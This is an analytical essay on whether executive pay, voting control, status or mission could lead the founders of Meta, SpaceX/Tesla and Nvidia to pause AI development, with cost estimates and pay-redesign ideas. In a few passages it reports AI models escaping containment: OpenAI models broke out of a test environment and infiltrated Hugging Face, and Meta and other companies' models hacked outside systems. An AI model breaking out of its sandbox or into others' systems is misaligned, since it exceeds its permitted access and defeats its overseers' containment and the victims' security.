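Huang has led Nvidia since he co-founded it in 1993, although he holds only 3% to 4% of the shares and has no extra voting rights. If every share voted, he would lose if about 52% of the other votes went against him, so his stake gives him almost no protection from being outvoted.

Jensen Huang has not publicly demanded voting power as Musk has, but this may be weak evidence of what he wants. Nvidia listed its shares in 1999, five years before Google's listing helped make dual-class shares popular with technology founders. He may also already have all the control he wants. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that chief executives whom people see as uniquely valuable have significant power over their boards even without formal control. Nvidia's directors are unlikely to overrule a chief executive whom investors credit with the company's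 success.

Huang keeps that kind of power only as long as investors believe in him. He might lose his job after years of poor results, while Zuckerberg could keep his.

### What control means for a pause

Shareholders would not normally vote on a pause. They elect the directors, who can replace the chief executive, so the founder's votes determine how easily investors could remove him for pausing or refusing to pause. The following figures assume that every share votes.

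| Company | Founder's share of votes | Share of the other votes needed to defeat him |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 61% | Impossible |
| SpaceX | About 82% | Impossible |
| Tesla | 20.3%, with the 2018 options | 63% |
| SpaceX and Tesla, if merged | About 56% | Impossible |
| Nvidia | 3% to 4% | About 52% |

Zuckerberg could hold back a model for a year, and Musk could stop training xAI's models, even if every other shareholder objected. Ford's investors closed his first company over that sort of delay. But Zuckerberg and Musk could also use their votes to keep going if investors became worried about safety and wanted a pause. Control therefore makes a pause depend more on what the founder wants, but doesn't by itself make one more or less likely.

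Musk is more vulnerable at Tesla. If he kept the robots off the market and the share price collapsed, shareholders could replace him with someone who would release the robots. This might deter him from pausing, or make any pause short. A merger would remove that threat, but also Tesla shareholders' power to force him to stop.

Of the founders, Huang would find it hardest to pause against investors' wishes. Refusing to sell chips would quickly reduce Nvidia's profits and could damage the investors' confidence that keeps him in charge. Investors who wanted a pause would also have a better chance of forcing one on him than on the other founders.

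Even a founder with a majority of the votes may need other people's money. SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025 and invested $12.7 billion in its AI business, according to Reuters. Investors can't vote Musk out, but they can refuse to buy new shares if they dislike his plans. Pausing the largest training runs would reduce the cash SpaceX needs, though it might also make investors less willing to provide it. Meta's advertising profits make Zuckerberg less dependent on investors.

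A founder who values control may also care who decides on the pause. He might accept one that he could begin and end himself, but resist the same pause if the board tried to impose it or pay him to accept it. The boards of Meta and SpaceX can't offer their founders control, because the founders already have it. Tesla's board can still offer Musk more votes, at least until a merger.

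## Status and mission: what the founders say and what they did about slowing down

Zuckerberg and Musk have enough votes at Meta and SpaceX to pause AI work, or to keep going, whatever the other shareholders want. Besides money and control, two motives could affect their choice: *status*, a founder's standing compared with his rivals, and *mission*, something he wants to happen in the world whether or not he profits from it. Either could outweigh pay, because getting more shares from the board wouldn't give a founder the best AI model or a safer world.

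### Why status makes it hard to pause alone

The executive in Chaigneau and colleagues' theory of fair pay wants recognition from his board. A founder may care more about his status among other founders and leading engineers. This kind of status depends on rank, so one founder can rise only if another falls.

Suppose Meta's models are three months ahead of one rival's and four months behind another's. If Meta alone pauses for six months, it ends up three months behind the first and ten behind the second. If all three companies pause for six months, the gaps stay the same. A founder who cared only about rank would resist pausing alone but might not mind pausing with everyone else.

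A founder who cared only about money would also rather pause with his rivals than alone, since customers can't leave for a better model if nobody is releasing one. But even a joint pause would delay each company's revenue from its next model. A founder who supports a joint pause that he expects to lower the share price is therefore acting as if something matters to him more than money.

The prediction changes if his company is behind. If everyone stops, he stays behind for longer. A limit on how powerful a model anyone may train would suit him much better, because the leaders would have to stop at the limit while he caught up. The same desire for status could therefore lead him to support a limit and oppose a general slowdown. His support for "slowing down" is hard to interpret without knowing which kind he means and whether his company is ahead or behind.

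### Why a mission can favour stopping or racing

If a founder thinks his next model could cause a catastrophe, he may refuse to release it whatever the board pays him. But if he thinks other companies would develop the same technology less carefully, he may feel obliged to stay ahead of them, and might see a bonus for pausing as a bribe to let them win.

Suppose he puts the chance of a catastrophe at 4% if his company is the first to build the most powerful AI, or 2% if it pauses for safety work and still gets there first. Pausing would lower his chance of being first from 50% to 30%. If *r* is the chance of a catastrophe when a rival gets there first, the total risk is:

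- Without a pause: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × r
- With a pause: 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × r

If he puts *r* at 5%, pausing lowers the total risk from 4.5% to 4.1%, but if he puts it at 10%, pausing raises the risk from 7% to 7.6%. Pausing and not pausing carry the same risk when *r* is 7%.

His decision therefore depends heavily on how dangerous he thinks his rivals are. Founders probably tend to think they are more careful than their competitors, so several of them could each conclude that racing is the responsible choice. A joint pause would remove much of this reason to race, because pausing would no longer lower anyone's chance of being first.

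A mission can also give a billionaire a reason to want more money. Musk's plan to colonise Mars, which the Delaware trial court found he sincerely believed in, could use up almost any pay award. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*. That is more than half of Zuckerberg's fortune, so no ordinary award could pay for much of it. But Meta can raise money by selling new shares, and it raises more when the share price is high, so even a founder who cared only about building AI would have a reason to protect the price.

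### When words and actions are evidence of a motive

Founders have good reason to describe their motives as a mission. It sounds better than wanting money or status, helps them recruit engineers, and requires no sacrifice. Economists call statements like this *cheap talk*. They may be true, but a founder with different motives could make them too. Few founders would say publicly that they want to outrank their rivals, so evidence that status motivates them has to come almost entirely from what they do.

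An action is better evidence of a motive if someone without that motive would not have taken it. Suppose two founders each have $250 billion, all in their own companies. One would give up 2% of his wealth to avoid releasing an unsafe model, and the other would give up nothing.

If a delay costs 0.1% of the company's value but avoids a scandal that would have cost 0.3%, both founders will delay. If the delay costs 1% after allowing for any scandal it prevents, only the first founder will delay. That loses him $2.5 billion, so his decision is good evidence that he cares about safety or some other benefit of delaying.

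Refusing to pause is harder to interpret because it usually protects the founder's wealth. A founder who refuses because he believes AI will benefit humanity looks the same from outside as one who refuses because he wants a higher share price.

### Zuckerberg's fear of being late

Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He said a company that plans for superintelligence in five years, when it is possible in three, would be out of position on what he expected to be the most important technology in history (Fortune, 2025).

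Someone who cared only about money could say this too, though it may sound like indifference to money. A wasted $200 billion would be about 11% of Meta's market value. If being late would cost Meta half its value, or $900 billion, then spending early would pay off on average as long as superintelligence had at least an 18% chance of arriving early.

Most of the money also belongs to other shareholders. If Meta wasted $200 billion, Zuckerberg would bear about $28 billion of the loss, but he would get much of the credit if Meta came first. His spending is therefore consistent with a desire for status, as it is with a sense of mission or an ordinary bet on future profits.

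In August 2026, Zuckerberg described a mission more directly in an essay that called the concentration of power the biggest risk from AI, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. The essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. If Zuckerberg believes this about concentration, he has a reason to keep racing, since Meta can't stop its rivals from dominating AI if it drops out. The belief is also convenient for Meta because it is behind. The Decoder reported that Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April, didn't match the models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

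### What Meta's Muse delay cost him

In a post on X on 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back Muse, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user), "for several months to focus on safety and security" (quoted in Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

Zuckerberg told the journalist Joanna Stern that Meta had a good version of Muse a few months earlier but wanted to get the privacy and security right. According to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*, Muse can connect to users' email, PayPal accounts and Apple Health data, among other services. A serious security failure could have exposed their money and medical records and ruined the product, so Meta had a strong commercial reason to wait. Zuckerberg said the delay was right for both people and Meta.

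Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. In July Zuckerberg told employees that AI agents had not advanced as quickly over the previous four months as Meta had expected, according to a recording Reuters obtained. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, said Zuckerberg was talking about the whole industry. Even so, Meta may have spent some of the extra months making Muse work better.

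The delay probably cost Zuckerberg little. If Muse is worth $100 billion to Meta and investors require a 10% annual return, putting off all its profits by three months would lower its value by about $2.5 billion. If rivals also took a tenth of its business in the meantime, Meta would lose another $10 billion. Zuckerberg's share of the combined loss would be about $1.75 billion, or 0.7% of his stake, before counting any benefit from avoiding a scandal. Muse could be worth much more or less than $100 billion, but a founder who cared only about money might well have made the same decision.

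Meta also kept training new models. Wang said in July that it was training its next one with about ten times the computing power it had used for Muse Spark. The delay therefore didn't test Zuckerberg's fear of being late to superintelligence. It shows that he will hold back a product for a few months without a special award, but not that he would stop a training run.

The delay counts slightly against the idea that Zuckerberg wants only status. He said Meta had not asked other companies to wait, so he risked letting them get further ahead.

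### Why he opposes an industry-wide slowdown

Three days before Zuckerberg's post, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Zuckerberg replied that each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, so none needed to wait for an agreement. He said that users would reject an agent that ignored their instructions, and that companies would be liable for harm their systems caused.

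Those incentives are real, but they work better for some harms than for others. Customers can stop using an agent that empties their bank accounts. But if the agent attacks a stranger's computers, customers may not notice, and Meta would pay only if the victim could identify the source and win a lawsuit. A company also can't pay compensation for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

Several motives could explain his position. He may sincerely think an agreement is unnecessary, or he may expect it to lower Meta's share price. Status would also give him a reason to object, because a general slowdown would keep Meta behind OpenAI and Anthropic for longer.

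He did offer one form of restraint, saying that Meta had committed to using most of its computing power for products that serve people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Meta could lose some status if its rivals' systems improved faster. But Meta earns its money from products, and "most" could leave nearly half of its computing power for other work, so keeping the promise might not require him to give up much.

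### Musk's pause letter and his AI company

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk had registered xAI earlier that month, and he announced it in July. At the launch he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build it well himself.

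This sequence fits the mission argument for racing, though it may look hypocritical. Someone who wanted everyone to stop, but expected that others wouldn't, could reasonably decide to compete. His private 2017 email about minimising existential risk is also better evidence of concern than the public letter, since he had no obvious audience to impress.

Still, Musk gave up almost nothing by signing the letter, because xAI had no model to pause. The letter proposed a limit at the level of the leading company, so OpenAI would have had to stop while xAI caught up. Musk also had a personal reason to want OpenAI slowed, since he had co-founded it and later sued it. A founder who cared only about money or status would have had strong reasons to sign.

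Founding xAI took far more of Musk's money and attention, but it doesn't show what motivated him either. He could have started the company, which became very valuable, to make AI safer, to beat OpenAI or to make a profit.

### "Dario is right"

In September 2026, Musk had another chance to support a slowdown. During a test, OpenAI's models had broken out of the environment meant to contain them and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. After this and other incidents, Amodei published his call for AI companies to slow down. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also agreed and said his company would follow Amodei in welcoming outside safety evaluators, as Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports.

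Musk's three-word reply didn't commit xAI to anything, and *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), a commentary on the exchange, argues that he gave up nothing by making it. President Trump then rejected the idea of pacing AI development, which made it more awkward to defend. Grech noted on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had publicly defended it since. The reply and the few days of silence are both weak evidence.

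The following month Musk backed a merger of SpaceX and Tesla, which he thinks would help the companies work together on AI. His support for it hardly suggests that he wants to slow down, though a merger wouldn't prevent him from pausing a particular model.

Stopping xAI's training while its rivals continued would be much better evidence that Musk is willing to slow down. If a six-month halt cut the value of the AI business by 20%, and that business is still about a fifth of SpaceX, the whole company would lose 4% of its value and Musk would lose about $33 billion. He might accept that loss for a mission, but a founder who wanted only money or status would not.

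Musk's purchase of Twitter makes it plausible that he would spend an enormous sum on something he cares about, but we can't infer from it whether he cares about slowing AI.

### Huang and the fear of failure

For decades Huang has told Nvidia's employees that the company is thirty days from going out of business. If fear of failure is what drives him, extra pay would do little to change his decisions, because he would still be afraid of failing. A pause would also be especially hard for him to accept, because the resulting drop in Nvidia's sales could look to him like the start of the collapse he has long warned about.

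But the saying is also a good way to keep employees working hard at a very successful company. It is weak evidence of what he feels, and even weaker evidence that money doesn't matter to him.

### How Huang and Zuckerberg reacted to the same tax

California's Proposition 40, which would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, gave a better test of how much Huang cares about money. When asked about it on 6 January 2026, Huang said he had "not even thought about it once" and was "perfectly fine" with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says He’s ‘Perfectly Fine’ With Billionaires Tax* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated his wealth at about $167 billion in April and his likely bill at more than $8 billion.

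Saying this cost Huang nothing and made him look generous, but staying in California could have cost him a lot. As first drafted, the measure covered anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, and Google's co-founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, were among the billionaires who left. If Huang thought the tax had a one-in-three chance of passing, his expected cost of staying was nearly $3 billion. Moretti and Wilson found that many billionaires move to avoid large tax bills, so his decision to stay is some evidence that he cares less about money than they do.

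He also had a business reason to stay in Silicon Valley, where the talent is. If he thought living elsewhere would lower Nvidia's value by more than 5%, staying would have made him more money even if the tax was certain to pass. He never had to pay it, because voters rejected the measure in November, with 52% against, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

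Zuckerberg, by contrast, told Meta's board in September that he planned to put his Palo Alto home up for sale, according to L.A. Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026). The board then created a class of nonvoting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without giving up any votes. CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg threatened to leave California over proposed billionaire tax, Meta says* reports that he agreed in return to remain a California resident for eight years, and estimates his tax bill at $12.4 billion.

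Meta said in its filing that Zuckerberg was worried about his voting power. But the bill was less than 1% of Meta's market value. If he had sold ordinary shares to pay it, his share of the votes would have fallen by about two percentage points, even after allowing for capital gains tax, and he would have kept a comfortable majority.

He may therefore care about even a small loss of votes, or he may have used the tax to get a share structure he had wanted since 2016. Meta also plans to sell the new shares to fund AI infrastructure, which it can now do without weakening his control. The deal is better evidence that he wants control than that he is indifferent to money. He accepted that he might have to pay the tax, but under the original draft he would have owed it even if he had moved.

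Huang's shares carried no extra votes, so by selling a twentieth of them he would have given up less than 0.2% of Nvidia's votes. The tax was almost purely a question of money for him, which makes his calm better evidence than Zuckerberg's alarm of how founders respond to money.

### Why Huang opposes slowing down

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's call, Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and argued against slowing AI. Huang told him he was right. Tiền Phong's *CEO Nvidia bật loa ngoài cho hàng trăm người nghe cuộc gọi* reports that Huang also said at the conference that AI companies could slow or pause their own work if they felt they were losing control. He praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and warned publicly about the risks of AI, but thought predictions of an apocalypse had no scientific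 basis.

Four days later Huang sounded less cautious. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," he told CBS News, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. He added that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe or unready product, and he put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero.

Huang's call to go as fast as possible can be consistent with his earlier advice, although *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) describes the two as opposites. He could believe both that a company should stop if it loses control and that no company has lost control. At another conference that week, he argued that people can control AI systems because people build them (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If he really puts the risk at zero, he has no mission-based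 reason to pause, because he sees no catastrophe to prevent.

Companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down their AI work, so Huang's opinion matches his financial interest. He may still be sincere, but we can't learn much about his motives from his opinion.

Huang's reaction to the California tax is weak evidence of why he opposes a slowdown. If most of his wealth is in Nvidia, a 5% fall in its share price would cost him about as much as the tax. He hadn't given the tax a thought, so a slowdown that cost him the same amount shouldn't trouble him much. Unless he expects a slowdown to lower the share price by far more than 5%, his opposition probably depends more on what he believes about AI, or on what a setback would mean for Nvidia, than on his own wealth.

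### How the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic compare

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses were short, but unlike the Muse delay, they interrupted training.

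Both companies' pauses also followed incidents in which their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Continuing without changes could have led to lawsuits, new regulation or another break-in, so both companies had a business reason to pause. The slowdown Amodei calls for would be a larger sacrifice, because Anthropic would improve its models more slowly even when nothing had gone wrong. How much he gives up will depend on how much Anthropic slows down and whether its rivals do the same.

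Pausing can also improve a founder's status if the people he wants to impress admire caution. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help slow the development of automated AI research. AI companies compete hard for such people, so a founder who paused might fall behind on model quality but gain respect from the engineers he needs. He could gain much less respect at a company whose staff worry less about safety.

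None of the founders mentioned executive pay when publicly explaining why they slowed down or refused to. Zuckerberg cited users, liability and Meta's own interests to explain the Muse delay, and Huang talked about American prosperity. Amodei came closest when he warned that commercial competition could make the risks worse, but he was talking about companies, not their leaders' pay.

The founders' silence about pay is weak evidence that it played no part. Zuckerberg has no award to mention, and few chief executives would admit that pay influenced a safety decision. The 2018 Tesla award is an exception because a lawsuit brought Musk's private emails into court. Similar records from a company that had considered a pause, such as board minutes or messages between the founder and his directors, would be much better evidence of whether pay mattered than founders' public statements.

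## What redesigned pay could change in a founder's decision to pause

Without private records, nobody can see how a founder weighs pay against the other things he wants. But we can estimate how much money he would lose by pausing, and compare that with what a board could offer him. His decision comes down to a sum of five changes:

change in his stake + change in his award + change in his control + change in his status + progress on his mission

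A founder pauses if the gains to him from pausing outweigh the losses. Control, status and mission have no market price, so each is counted as the amount of money he would give up for it.

### How large a payment would have to be

On money alone, the award needed to offset a pause is

ownership share × lasting percentage fall in value × market value

Musk owns about 20% of Tesla, counting his 2018 options, and the company is worth about $1.6 trillion. If a pause permanently lowered its value by 20%, he would lose 0.20 × 0.20 × $1.6 trillion, or $64 billion. The first tranche of his 2025 award would bring him about $8 billion. If the board gave him that tranche for pausing, it would cover about an eighth of his loss.

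Tesla would have to pay Musk more than $64 billion, because he owns a fifth of the company. About $200 million of every $1 billion it gave him would come out of the value of his own shares, so he would break even at $80 billion ($64 billion ÷ 0.8). That is about six years of Tesla's adjusted EBITDA, at the $13 billion a year given in Meridian Compensation Partners' *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025).

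| Founder and company | Share owned | Market value | Founder's loss from a lasting 20% fall | Payment needed from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, Tesla | 20% | $1.6 trillion | $64 billion | $80 billion |
| Musk, SpaceX | 42% | $1.85 trillion | $155 billion | $268 billion |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | 14% | $1.8 trillion | $50 billion | $59 billion |
| Huang, Nvidia | 3.5% | $4.8 trillion | $33 billion | $35 billion |

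Some of these figures are rough. The table uses 42% for Musk's share of SpaceX, from The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), but Reuters puts it at nearly half. SpaceX's market value comes from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger*. Nvidia's is implied by Fortune's April estimate that Huang is worth $167 billion, if all of that is in Nvidia shares. Meta's market value has changed a good deal during the year. Zuckerberg's loss would be $42 billion at the $1.5 trillion value listed in Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) before the May meeting.

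At SpaceX, a 20% fall would be like losing the entire AI business, which made up a fifth of the company when SpaceX bought xAI. Nvidia depends on selling chips, so a long refusal to supply them could reduce its value by more than 20%. Huang's loss is the smallest in the table, but it is still about 670 times his recent annual pay.

### Why a temporary or shared pause costs less

The formula counts only lasting losses. If Meta's share price fell when Zuckerberg announced a pause and recovered when he ended it, he would lose nothing unless he had sold shares while the price was down, or had borrowed against them and the lender demanded repayment.

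A pause can do lasting damage by delaying profits and by letting rivals take business. Suppose half of Tesla's value depends on future robots and robotaxis, and investors require a 10% annual return. A six-month delay would lower the value of that half by about 5%, and of the whole company by 2.5%. If rivals took a tenth of the robot and robotaxi business in the meantime, Tesla would lose another 5% of its value. Musk's share of the loss would be about $24 billion, with $8 billion from the delay and $16 billion from the lost business.

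If every rival paused too, he would lose only the $8 billion. Under the same assumptions, but with a fifth of Meta's value depending on new AI products, Zuckerberg would lose about $7.5 billion by pausing alone and $2.5 billion by pausing with everyone else.

An agreement between rivals could therefore save Musk $16 billion, twice what the first tranche would bring him, without Tesla paying him anything. Some senior people at these companies want to make an agreement easier. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the same petition to the American government as Amodei, according to Fortune (2026).

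Huang could lose a lot of money from a joint pause that cost Zuckerberg very little. An agreement between chipmakers would stop competitors from taking Nvidia's customers, but one between AI developers would reduce the demand for its chips.

### If money matters to a founder, his shares matter more than his award

Given these figures, a board would struggle to sway Zuckerberg with a normal award. An award can matter to him only if he still cares about having more money, and if he does, a $50 billion loss on his shares will matter far more.

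This dilemma is strongest when the award is small, pays only money and has no particular use. Musk's awards at Tesla and SpaceX don't fit that description very well.

Tesla's preliminary estimate valued Musk's 2025 award at $87.75 billion, more than a quarter of what his Tesla shares and options are worth now. Much of that value depends on market-value targets far above today's level, so a lasting 20% fall in the share price would probably lower it by more than 20%. If the award lost 40% of its estimated value, or $35 billion, the pause would cost Musk $99 billion instead of $64 billion. The award is large enough to matter, but its current terms make a costly pause less attractive.

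Musk's plans for Mars give him a use for more money, but even if he earned a tranche of the Tesla award tomorrow, he couldn't sell the shares until 2033. A cash payment would be more useful to him, though Tesla would struggle to afford one large enough to offset a long pause.

Supporting his mission could also backfire. Under a proposed windfall clause, an AI company would promise to give away profits above a certain level. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum post, points out that a chief executive normally faces pressure from the board, the share price and the risk of missing incentive pay. If a founder could choose how to spend the donated profits, he might care even more about winning the race, because winning would pay for his mission.

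Votes may be the most valuable thing Tesla has to offer Musk. Tesla's corporate secretary votes his unearned award shares in the same proportions as other shareholders vote theirs, so they give him no influence. Based on the award's share counts, he would pass the 25% of votes he has requested only when he earned the seventh tranche, which requires a market value of $5 trillion. The board could let him vote some shares sooner if he accepted safety conditions. This would cost Tesla no cash, and he has publicly asked for votes since 2024. But other shareholders might object, and his added votes would make it harder for them to hold him to the conditions. A merger with SpaceX would also remove most of his reason to accept.

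If Musk wants recognition, public credit for meeting a difficult safety target might also matter to him. This would be easy to try, but it would work only if people he respects thought the target was worth meeting.

### Why a short pause hardly affects the Tesla award

Musk has until September 2035 to meet the targets in his 2025 award. Under the agreement attached to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a target he has met stays met even if Tesla's market value or profit later falls. A six-month pause would cost him a tranche only if Tesla would otherwise have met the target in the last six months before the deadline.

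In December 2026, the deadline was about 105 months away. Suppose Tesla was certain to reach $2 trillion before the deadline and was equally likely to do so in any month. A six-month delay would then have a 6 in 105 chance of costing Musk the first tranche. With the tranche worth $8 billion, his expected loss on it would be less than $500 million, compared with $8 billion on his existing shares even if every rival paused.

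A short pause in the summer of 2030 could make Musk miss the award's five-year cut-off, so he would have to stay at Tesla until 2035 instead of 2033 for the shares to vest. The pause would have less effect on when he could sell, because he must keep the shares for at least five years after earning them. Earning a tranche in October 2030 instead of August would move the earliest date he could sell it from August 2035 to October 2035.

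The cost of a pause to Musk rises sharply near the end of the award period. The last tranche would be worth about $73 billion to him at a market value of $8.5 trillion, and he would lose all of it if he met the final target a month late. That tranche requires three years of $400 billion in adjusted EBITDA, and the first would have to begin by about the middle of 2032, so a pause around then could leave too little time. If the board wanted to keep that cost low, it could extend the deadlines by the length of any pause that independent safety experts had supported.

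The award already allows for delays outside Tesla's control. If a new law, a war or another outside event seriously impaired Tesla's ability to meet its targets for robots, robotaxis or driving subscriptions, Musk could earn tranches after September 2028 without the required operational milestones. Tesla would still have to meet the market-value targets and sustain them over a full year as well as the usual shorter periods.

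A voluntary pause wouldn't qualify, because Tesla controls it. If Musk thought the robots were unsafe, he would therefore do better under the award if a regulator stopped sales than if he stopped them himself. Tesla could remove that difference by extending the allowance to voluntary safety pauses. But the change would probably matter less than a pause's effect on Tesla's share price.

### Who could change the founders' pay

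Tesla's board can't rewrite most of Musk's existing award without him. Any modification needs his signature and the approval of directors without a conflict of interest. The board could attach different conditions to a new award, but Musk would have to want the award enough to accept those conditions.

Tesla's shareholders have also shown little interest in restraining his pay. Both main firms that advise shareholders on voting opposed the 2025 award, but more than 75% of the votes cast supported it, according to Meridian Compensation Partners. At the same meeting, only about 9% supported a proposal on whether Tesla could include sustainability targets in executive pay.

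The merger talks give Tesla's directors and shareholders more bargaining power than usual, because Musk wants the deal and needs their approval. They could ask for safety conditions in any awards that replace his current ones.

SpaceX's board may be able to amend Musk's pay plan as freely as the experts told Reuters, but he holds 93.6% of the Class B shares that elect most of its directors (investingLive, 2026). In practice, a redesign would therefore depend on his agreement.

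At Meta, the board could offer Zuckerberg an award but couldn't make him accept it, and shareholders couldn't pass a proposal he opposed. Based on Boardroom Alpha's attendance figures for the May 2026 meeting, such a proposal would have received only about 34% of the votes even if every Class A share there had supported it. Shareholders won't have another advisory vote on executive pay until 2028, according to a proposal in PRI's *Annual Vote Regarding Executive Pay at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* to make the vote annual.

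Nvidia's directors have the most freedom to act, because they regularly decide on new stock grants and could change the conditions of the next one. But Huang's grants are so small that new conditions would have little influence on him.

### Dropping growth targets

Dropping pay targets that reward faster AI development may remove only part of a founder's incentive not to pause. If Tesla removed its robot, robotaxi and driving-subscription targets, Musk could withhold those products without risking an operational milestone. But he would still need Tesla to be worth $2 trillion or more, and investors would presumably still expect robots and robotaxis.

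Dropping the market-value targets too could make things worse. Suppose Tesla let Musk keep all 423.7 million award shares just for staying, but still subtracted the grant-day share price from the value of each share. At today's market value, the award would be worth nearly $70 billion, and a lasting 20% fall in the share price would reduce that by about $40 billion, slightly more than the $35 billion in the earlier example. Tesla would have paid him nearly $70 billion without reducing what he would lose by pausing.

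Fixed cash pay wouldn't lose value during a pause. But it would give Musk no reason to pause, and his existing shares would still lose just as much.

SpaceX could drop the requirement for data centres in space from Musk's award, but that target is too remote to have much effect on whether he pauses soon. Nvidia could replace the profit and share-return targets in Huang's grants with a requirement to stay at the company, so that refusing an unsafe sale wouldn't reduce his pay. This might protect up to about $50 million of his pay in a year, though he could still lose billions on his shares. Meta has no award for Zuckerberg, so it has no growth targets to drop.

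### Making an award depend on safety

A board could instead let a founder keep an award only if his company met safety conditions. For example, Tesla could count a robot towards the target of 1 million only if its model had passed an independent safety test. Musk would then have a reason to delay a robot that seemed likely to fail the test.

This could be powerful at Tesla because the award is already so large. Suppose it is worth the preliminary estimate of $87.75 billion to Musk, and he would lose all of it by breaking a safety condition. A six-month pause on his own would cost him $24 billion in the earlier example. He would come out ahead financially by pausing if it lowered his chance of losing the award by at least

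$24 billion ÷ $87.75 billion, or about 27 percentage points

That is a large reduction, but it is plausible if an outside evaluator is already warning that a product will fail. This is the best argument that redesigned pay could change a founder's decision. Tesla would be threatening an award Musk already has, so it wouldn't need to find another $24 billion.

Musk would have to agree to the condition first, though, and might ask for a larger award in return. It would cover only Tesla's robots and driving software, unless, after a merger, the company rewrote the award to include xAI's models.

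The SpaceX award could be even larger. Fortune put the potential value of its Mars shares at $600 billion or more. But if Musk gives himself a 1% chance of earning them all, they are worth about $6 billion to him before allowing for the long wait. A safety condition on the shares would put at most that $6 billion at risk, while a six-month halt to xAI's training might cost him $33 billion.

Zuckerberg would need a new award that depends on meeting a safety condition. If he expected to lose $7.5 billion by pausing alone, and the pause lowered his chance of failing the condition by 30 percentage points, the award would have to be worth $25 billion, a tenth of his existing stake, to offset that loss. Nvidia's board could make all of Huang's next grant depend on safety, but he would stand to lose $50 million, about 0.03% of his wealth.

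The condition would be hard to write. If a founder loses his award whenever his company reports a serious incident, he has a reason to discourage reporting. If the board decides whether he has met the condition, directors who depend on his goodwill may be lenient. Basing the award on independent tests before release would be better, but he might have his engineers focus on passing the tests rather than making the system safer.

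Few published proposals try to tie pay to AI safety, and the closest ones don't apply to the founders. At Meta's 2026 meeting, shareholders proposed that the pay committee study whether to link senior executives' pay to child safety. Proxy Impact (2026), which campaigned for the proposal, argued that lawsuits, regulation and harm to children had become a financial risk. According to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary*, Meta's board opposed all of the shareholder proposals, and they received low support. Even if the child safety proposal had passed, Zuckerberg had no performance pay that the committee could have linked to child safety.

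*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the LessWrong forum, is about employees who judge whether AI systems are dangerous. Its reasoning also applies to founders, because anyone who owns shares loses money by reporting a costly risk. But a founder already owns his shares, so a board can't remove that incentive by choosing how to pay him, as it can with an evaluator.

A board that rewarded a pause would be doing something quite unusual. Most companies that include AI in executive pay reward adopting it and building the ability to use it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI in Incentive Plans*. Meridian also suggests that very large awards for ambitious targets may become necessary as technology companies compete to build the best AI model.

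### Longer holding periods

An executive who can sell his shares next month may release a product early, profit from the higher share price and leave other people with any later damage. Making him hold the shares for years gives him a reason to care about that damage. Semafor made a similar argument for Musk's Tesla award, calling its long-term focus a better model than the short-term measures in most chief executives' pay.

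Holding periods could make a temporary fall in the share price less worrying, since the executive can't sell his shares then anyway. But they also keep his wealth tied to the company, so he still has a strong reason to avoid a pause that would do it lasting damage. They encourage caution only if he believes that pausing will protect the company's long-term value.

Longer holding periods would probably change very little for these founders. Musk must already keep any Tesla shares he earns for at least five years, and he can't sell his SpaceX award shares until he meets the award's remote targets. Huang's board could require him to keep new grants until he retires, but he has kept far more stock than that by choice. Zuckerberg has no award to hold for longer. He could promise not to sell his existing shares for ten years after a major release, but Meta's board couldn't make him.

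### Paying executives like lenders

A company's lender is repaid a fixed sum if the company survives, however well it does, but may lose most of that money if the company goes bankrupt. Boards can give executives a similar stake through *debt-like pay*, such as a large pension that the company couldn't pay in full after a bankruptcy. An executive with such a pension has less reason to gamble, because a big success wouldn't increase the pension but a bankruptcy would reduce it.

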